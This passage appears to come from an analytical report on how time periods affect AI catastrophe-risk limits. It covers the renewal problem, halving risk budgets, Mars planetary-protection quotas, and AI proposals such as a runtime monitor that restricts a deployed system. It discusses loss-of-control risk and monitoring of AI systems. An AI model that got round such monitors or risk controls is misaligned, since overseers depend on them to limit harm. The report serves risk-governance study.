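| Extinction or similar because humans cannot control AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |

To be consistent, the answer without a time limit only has to be at least as high as the answer for 100 years, and this holds for both the medians and the means. Different people answered each version, and the gap between the means is small enough that it could be due to chance.

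If the risk continued at 14.4% per century, the cumulative risk would reach 54% after five centuries. The similar answers therefore make sense if respondents see AI mainly as a transition risk that will be over within a century, or if they had roughly the next century in mind in both cases. Asking the same people about several periods would help separate these explanations.

The median answer to the third version, which asked about extinction through loss of control, was twice as high as the median for extinction from AI in general. This is illogical, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more probable than all the ways combined. Naming a specific cause apparently affected the answers more than adding a time limit did.

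Later work sometimes omits the time period. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from superintelligence, based on such surveys, but doesn't specify what period this covers. If the 15% comes from a constant annual risk over a century, a government planning for the next ten years faces a risk of 1.6%. If it comes from the transition to superintelligence itself, a government that makes the transition within those ten years faces the full 15%.

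## Ways to choose the period

A figure such as 15% becomes usable once the assessor names a period, and there are five main ways to choose one.

An assessor can count the risk up to the next review, when the decision-maker can change course. NASA's mission limit works much like this, as do Anthropic's risk ratings in practice, since they stand until the next report. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes reviews triggered by events instead of dates. A coordinator would score each system by multiplying its training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for autonomy and one for reach (the share of users and other software it could affect). The score would determine the required safety buffers, and the coordinator would update it whenever the system's reach changed. This would catch a jump in traffic that a six-month schedule could miss. But the coordinator would measure both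 factors against the current industry leader, so if every system's reach doubled, no score would change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a similar danger with marginal risk, where total risk can rise unnoticed because developers compare themselves with a moving baseline.

The period can also run until the last harm the decision could cause. The National Academy of Sciences wanted something close to this for Yucca Mountain, where the greatest danger may be hundreds of thousands of years away. For AI, it would mean counting the harm that hidden flaws and published weights cause long after the developer has retired the model. The estimate could then depend mostly on guesses about how soon someone would find and repair the damage.

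Nuclear regulators assess risk over a standard period of one year. This makes plants comparable and stops operators from choosing a flattering period. A standard year suits a reactor that runs steadily for decades better than an AI system whose traffic might grow tenfold in a year. A yearly limit also resets each year, regardless of the total risk so far.

A regulator can instead set a limit on total risk and divide it among periods, models or companies, as the organisers of Mars exploration did in the 1960s. This is the only one of the five ways that limits the total directly, but someone has to enforce the shares, and each share may be too small to measure.

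Finally, a developer can publish the whole curve of risk against time, as reliability engineers often do for components. A curve would show that the agent in the running example crosses 1% on day 101, and that an agent with early faults can become the safer choice after day 130. Readers would still have to decide which point on the curve matters, and the estimates for the latest dates may be little more than guesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' policies, recommends that developers state the maximum risk they would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. It gave one developer a score of 3% for setting a risk tolerance. A developer that published a curve could add limits at several points, such as 0.25% over 90 days and 1% over a year.

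### The renewal problem

Suppose a regulator allows a 1% chance of disaster in each 90-day period, and a developer uses the whole allowance every time. A year contains about 4.06 such periods and ten years about 40.6, so the regulator has permitted

1 − 0.99^4.06 = 4.0% over one year, and 1 − 0.99^40.6 = 33% over ten.

To keep the risk over a year to 1%, the regulator needs a limit L of about 0.25% per period, found by solving (1 − L)^4.06 = 0.99. The table gives the same calculation for other periods.

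| Length of each period | Risk that a 1% limit permits in one year | Risk it permits in ten years | Limit per period that holds ten years to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 97% | Almost 100% | 0.0003% |
| 90 days | 4.0% | 33% | 0.025% |
| Six months | 2.0% | 18% | 0.05% |
| One year | 1% | 9.6% | 0.1% |

A developer who applies for renewal on day 91 can reasonably argue that the first 90 days passed without a disaster, so the risk from that period is over unless there is hidden damage. The developer can also argue that the next 90 days are no more dangerous than the first, so benefits that justified a 1% risk before still justify it.

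This argument works if the benefits of one period justify a 1% risk, but not if 1% is the most risk people should bear in total, because anyone who plans to renew after every quiet period is accepting the 33% risk from the start.

Looking further ahead at each review slows the growth of total risk but doesn't stop it. Suppose the developer has to show every 90 days that the risk over the coming year is at most 1%. An agent with a constant hazard exactly at that limit would pass every review, and its total risk would reach 9.6% in ten years.

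### A finite total for an unlimited future

A fixed total can cover an unlimited future if the shares shrink fast enough. One way is to give period k a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the budget, since

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

An assessor can split a fixed risk budget across successive 90-day periods by giving each period half the share of the one before. With a total budget of 1%, the first period gets 0.5%, the second gets 0.25%, and the tenth gets about 0.001%. If the risk in each period stays within its share, Boole's inequality guarantees that the chance of a disaster over all time stays within the budget, even if the periods are not independent.

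No agent with a constant hazard can stay within such shares forever. If every period carries a risk of at least ε, then n periods need a budget of about nε, which eventually exceeds any finite total. An agent 100 times safer than the one in the running example, with a 0.009% risk per period, stays within its share for only the first six periods. An agent 1,000 times safer does so for ten. Each tenfold improvement in safety adds only about ten months.

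Other shares fall more slowly. For example, the fractions 1/(k(k + 1)), which start at 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, also add up to 1 and would let the same two agents run for 10 and 32 periods.

Strict shares can also leave most of the risk budget unused. Under the halving rule, the agent that is 100 times safer has to stop after using only 0.054 percentage points of its 1% budget. If it could carry unused risk forward, the budget would last about 27 years.

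A clean record alone also cannot show that an agent will stay within its shrinking shares of risk forever. By the rule of three, after k periods without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the risk per period is about 3/k. These bounds add up to infinity over an unlimited future, so shares with a finite total must repeatedly fall below them. The assessor therefore needs some prior confidence that the agent has no dangerous fault, as in confidence bootstrapping.

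The most obvious objection to shrinking shares is that they favour whoever comes first. If the shares go to successive developers, the first is allowed a 0.5% risk and the tenth only 0.001%. A tenth developer with a 0.005% risk would fail, although that is a hundredth of the risk allowed to the first.

Equal shares would avoid this, but a finite budget split equally among an unlimited number of developers would give each of them nothing. A regulator could keep the early shares small to save more for later developers, or let newcomers buy shares from earlier ones, but the shares would still have to shrink eventually. Someone who thinks this is unfair to later generations could argue for a larger total, or for a limit that covers a fixed number of years, after which the people alive at the time would set the next one.

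### Dividing the risk of contaminating Mars

The best-documented example of dividing up a total risk comes from planetary protection, the effort to keep Earth's microbes off other planets. If a spacecraft carried microbes to Mars and they spread, scientists might never learn whether Mars had life of its own. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) describes how the rules developed.

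In 1964 COSPAR, an international committee on space research, set limits for each spacecraft. A craft meant to land or enter the atmosphere could have at most a one in 10,000 chance of carrying a single living organism. At the time, Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman expected 60 landers. If each had been exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one carried an organism would have been 0.6%.

In 1969 COSPAR added a limit of one in 1,000 on the total chance of contaminating a planet during the "period of biological exploration". It then allotted fractions of this probability to the spacefaring nations. If the whole amount had been divided equally among the 60 landers and 30 other missions that Sagan and Coleman expected, each mission would have received about one in 90,000.

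The quarantine was meant to protect the search for life, so the period could end when the search did. Planners defined the period either by an expected number of missions or experiments, or by dates, such as 1968 to 1988. Counting missions has the advantage that the period lasts longer if exploration is slow. The search for life on Mars was not finished by 1988, and NASA later used periods of 20 and 50 years that restart with each launch. This brings back the renewal problem, because each new mission pushes the end of the protected period later.

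Engineers also had to divide each mission's share among the ways it could go wrong. Chamberlain (1967), in *The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model*, did this at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) for a planned Mars mission with two spacecraft on one rocket. The model starts with three sources of risk, the rocket and each spacecraft, and divides them into ever smaller ones, such as leaking gas, a meteorite breaking up an orbiter, or a puncture in the barrier around a sterile capsule. Because every probability was tiny, Chamberlain could add them up. The project's quarantine office would then allocate a maximum probability to each source, and engineers would design the mission so that their estimates stayed below it. Where they could not calculate an estimate, they would use the allocation to guide their judgement.

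Chamberlain acknowledged that testing such small probabilities would be "hopelessly long and costly", and that the chance of having overlooked an important source might be larger than the allocation for everything unforeseen. He concluded that the model could not prove a mission met the limit, but thought it was still worth making a rational attempt.

The hardest number to estimate was the chance that a microbe from Earth would grow on Mars. The probability of contamination was the number of microbes on board multiplied by the chances of surviving sterilisation and the journey, reaching the surface, escaping from the spacecraft and growing there. Between 1964 and 1978, estimates of the chance of growth varied by up to ten orders of magnitude. In 1978 a committee reluctantly proposed values from below 10⁻¹⁰ for some regions of Mars to 10⁻⁷ for the polar caps. Suppose a lander is allowed a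 one in 100,000 chance of contaminating Mars, and every microbe on board survives and escapes onto the surface. The lander may carry 100,000 microbes if the chance of growth is 10⁻¹⁰, but only 100 if it is 10⁻⁷.

In 1984 COSPAR stopped centring its policy on this method and adopted categories based on destination and type of mission. Another committee endorsed the change in 1992. According to the National Academies, virtually every group that had analysed the probabilistic approach had raised concerns about its uncertainty. Under the rules that followed, a Mars lander without life-detection instruments may carry up to 300,000 spores. For a lander that looks for living organisms, the limit is equivalent to 30 spores, at least for the parts that handle its samples.

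Like the capability thresholds in AI developers' policies, planetary protection categories prescribe precautions without specifying a probability of harm. Engineers can check a spore count far more easily than a one in 90,000 chance of contamination. But the categories no longer limit the total risk across all missions, so 20 landers can each comply without anyone adding up their risks.

Planetary protection still uses probabilities. JPL slides describe a limit of one in 10,000 per mission for contaminating an ocean or other liquid water on an icy body, and sketch how to adapt the limit to Mars. A hundred missions at that limit would have about a 1% chance of at least one contamination.

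### Risk budgets for AI

Three recent proposals for AI leave the period to whoever uses them, or do without one.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that monitors a deployed AI and intervenes when its estimated risk is too high. The organisation sets separate risk budgets for the AI's data, hardware and model, and the monitor uses the AI's behaviour to estimate which of the three is causing the problem. In an invented medical example, the system finds that the data poses a high risk and restricts the AI to approved sources.

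One of their theorems limits the chance that any of the three budgets is exceeded during the next T steps. It divides the allowed probability δ among steps and budgets, and the simplest division gives each budget δ/(3T) per step. With δ at 1% and one step a day, each budget is allowed 0.0037% a day over 90 days, or 0.00009% a day over ten years. The organisation has to choose T. The guarantee covers only the next T steps, so an organisation that keeps renewing it faces the renewal problem again.

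The δ in this theorem is the chance of exceeding a budget, not of a disaster. An AI could stay within all three budgets and still cause a disaster if the budgets allow some risk of one. For an endless run, another theorem limits the long-run average amount by which the estimated risks exceed their thresholds, but not the chance that they ever exceed them. Both results depend on strong assumptions about the monitor's accuracy or its ability to reduce risk. Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested the system experimentally.

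*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) provides a calculator for a failure budget, which is set as a rate with no end date. The budget allows 1 failure per 1,000 requests for critical decisions such as lending, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. A critical failure counts as three and a minor one as a half. Legal, compliance, product and machine-learning teams decide together which of the four categories applies before anyone chooses a model.

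Bajaj demonstrates the budget only on an invented financial firm, and the example contains an error. The firm's lending assistant has a weighted total of 5 failures in 100,000 requests. That is 5% of its budget by the paper's formula, but the table gives 50% and a warning. The calculation also counts only observed failures. In the same paper, 19 of 36 public incidents set off no alert, so a team could exceed its budget without knowing it.

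*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to solving the problem of unstated periods. It adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace, in which assessors trace the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimate the probability of each. Before starting, the assessors record a single time frame for the whole assessment, such as one year or five. They also record which versions of the AI the assessment covers, from a single build to a product line and its expected successors.

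The method uses the term "accrual" for risks that are small in the short term but build up to a significant probability later. Only the more detailed versions of the assessment include a separate step for accrual. The version recommended for standard use omits it, but assessors should still consider how often a harm could occur within the time frame. The method's workbook was an early version in initial user testing.

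A longer time frame can raise the assessed risk. Wisakanto and colleagues combine bands of probability and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. If a disaster caused by the agent in the running example would kill at least 40,000 people but fewer than 3.5 million, the agent's risk level is 6 over 90 days, 7 over one year and 8 over five years. The organisation still has to decide which level is acceptable.

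### The same agent under each proposal

The table applies these approaches to the agent in the running example. Except in the row for the failure budget, the limit is 1%.

| Approach | Agent's risk | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next review in 90 days | 0.9% | Accept | The developer could really withdraw the agent |
| Next review in 180 days | 1.8% | Reject | Traffic stays level for 180 days |
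| Standard year | 3.6% | Reject | Traffic stays level for a year |
| Last harm from 16 months of service | 4.8% | Reject | Nobody repairs the damage in time |
| Ten-year total in equal shares | 0.9% in a period that allows 0.025% | Reject | The agent or its successors run for ten years |
| Unlimited total in halving shares | 0.9% in a period that allows 0.5% | Reject | The agent cannot borrow from later periods |
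| Bajaj's strictest failure budget | 0.0000003 weighted failures per 1,000 tasks, with 1 allowed | Accept | Observers notice every failure |
| Whole curve | 0.9% at 90 days, 31% at ten years | None without a chosen point | The hazard stays constant |

The agent comes in under the failure budget by a factor of more than three million. At a million tasks a day, the budget would allow 333 critical failures a day. It may be useful for ordinary mistakes, but it is far too loose for disasters.

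Banerjee and Raju's system would need budgets and a value for T to give a result. The scoring system in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* would need the agent's training compute, autonomy and reach, and would give a score instead of a probability.

The 90-day result is the most sensitive to assumptions. If traffic doubled on the first day, the risk would be 1.8% and the agent would fail the assessment. A review can catch a hidden flaw, but if each task independently carries a one-in-ten-billion risk, there is no flaw to find, and the next 90 days will be as risky as the last. In that case, the review protects people only if the developer is willing to stop an agent that has done nothing wrong.

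Repair could change the other results. Suppose the one-in-ten-billion figure is the chance of starting a disaster that people might still prevent. They would then have to prevent about 73% of these disasters to bring the one-year risk down to 1%, and about 97% to bring the ten-year risk down to the same level.

The developer could also limit the number of tasks instead of the time. At this failure rate, a total risk of 1% allows about 100 million tasks, however the regulator divides them. The agent would reach that limit in 100 days at its current traffic, or in ten years at about 27,500 tasks a day.
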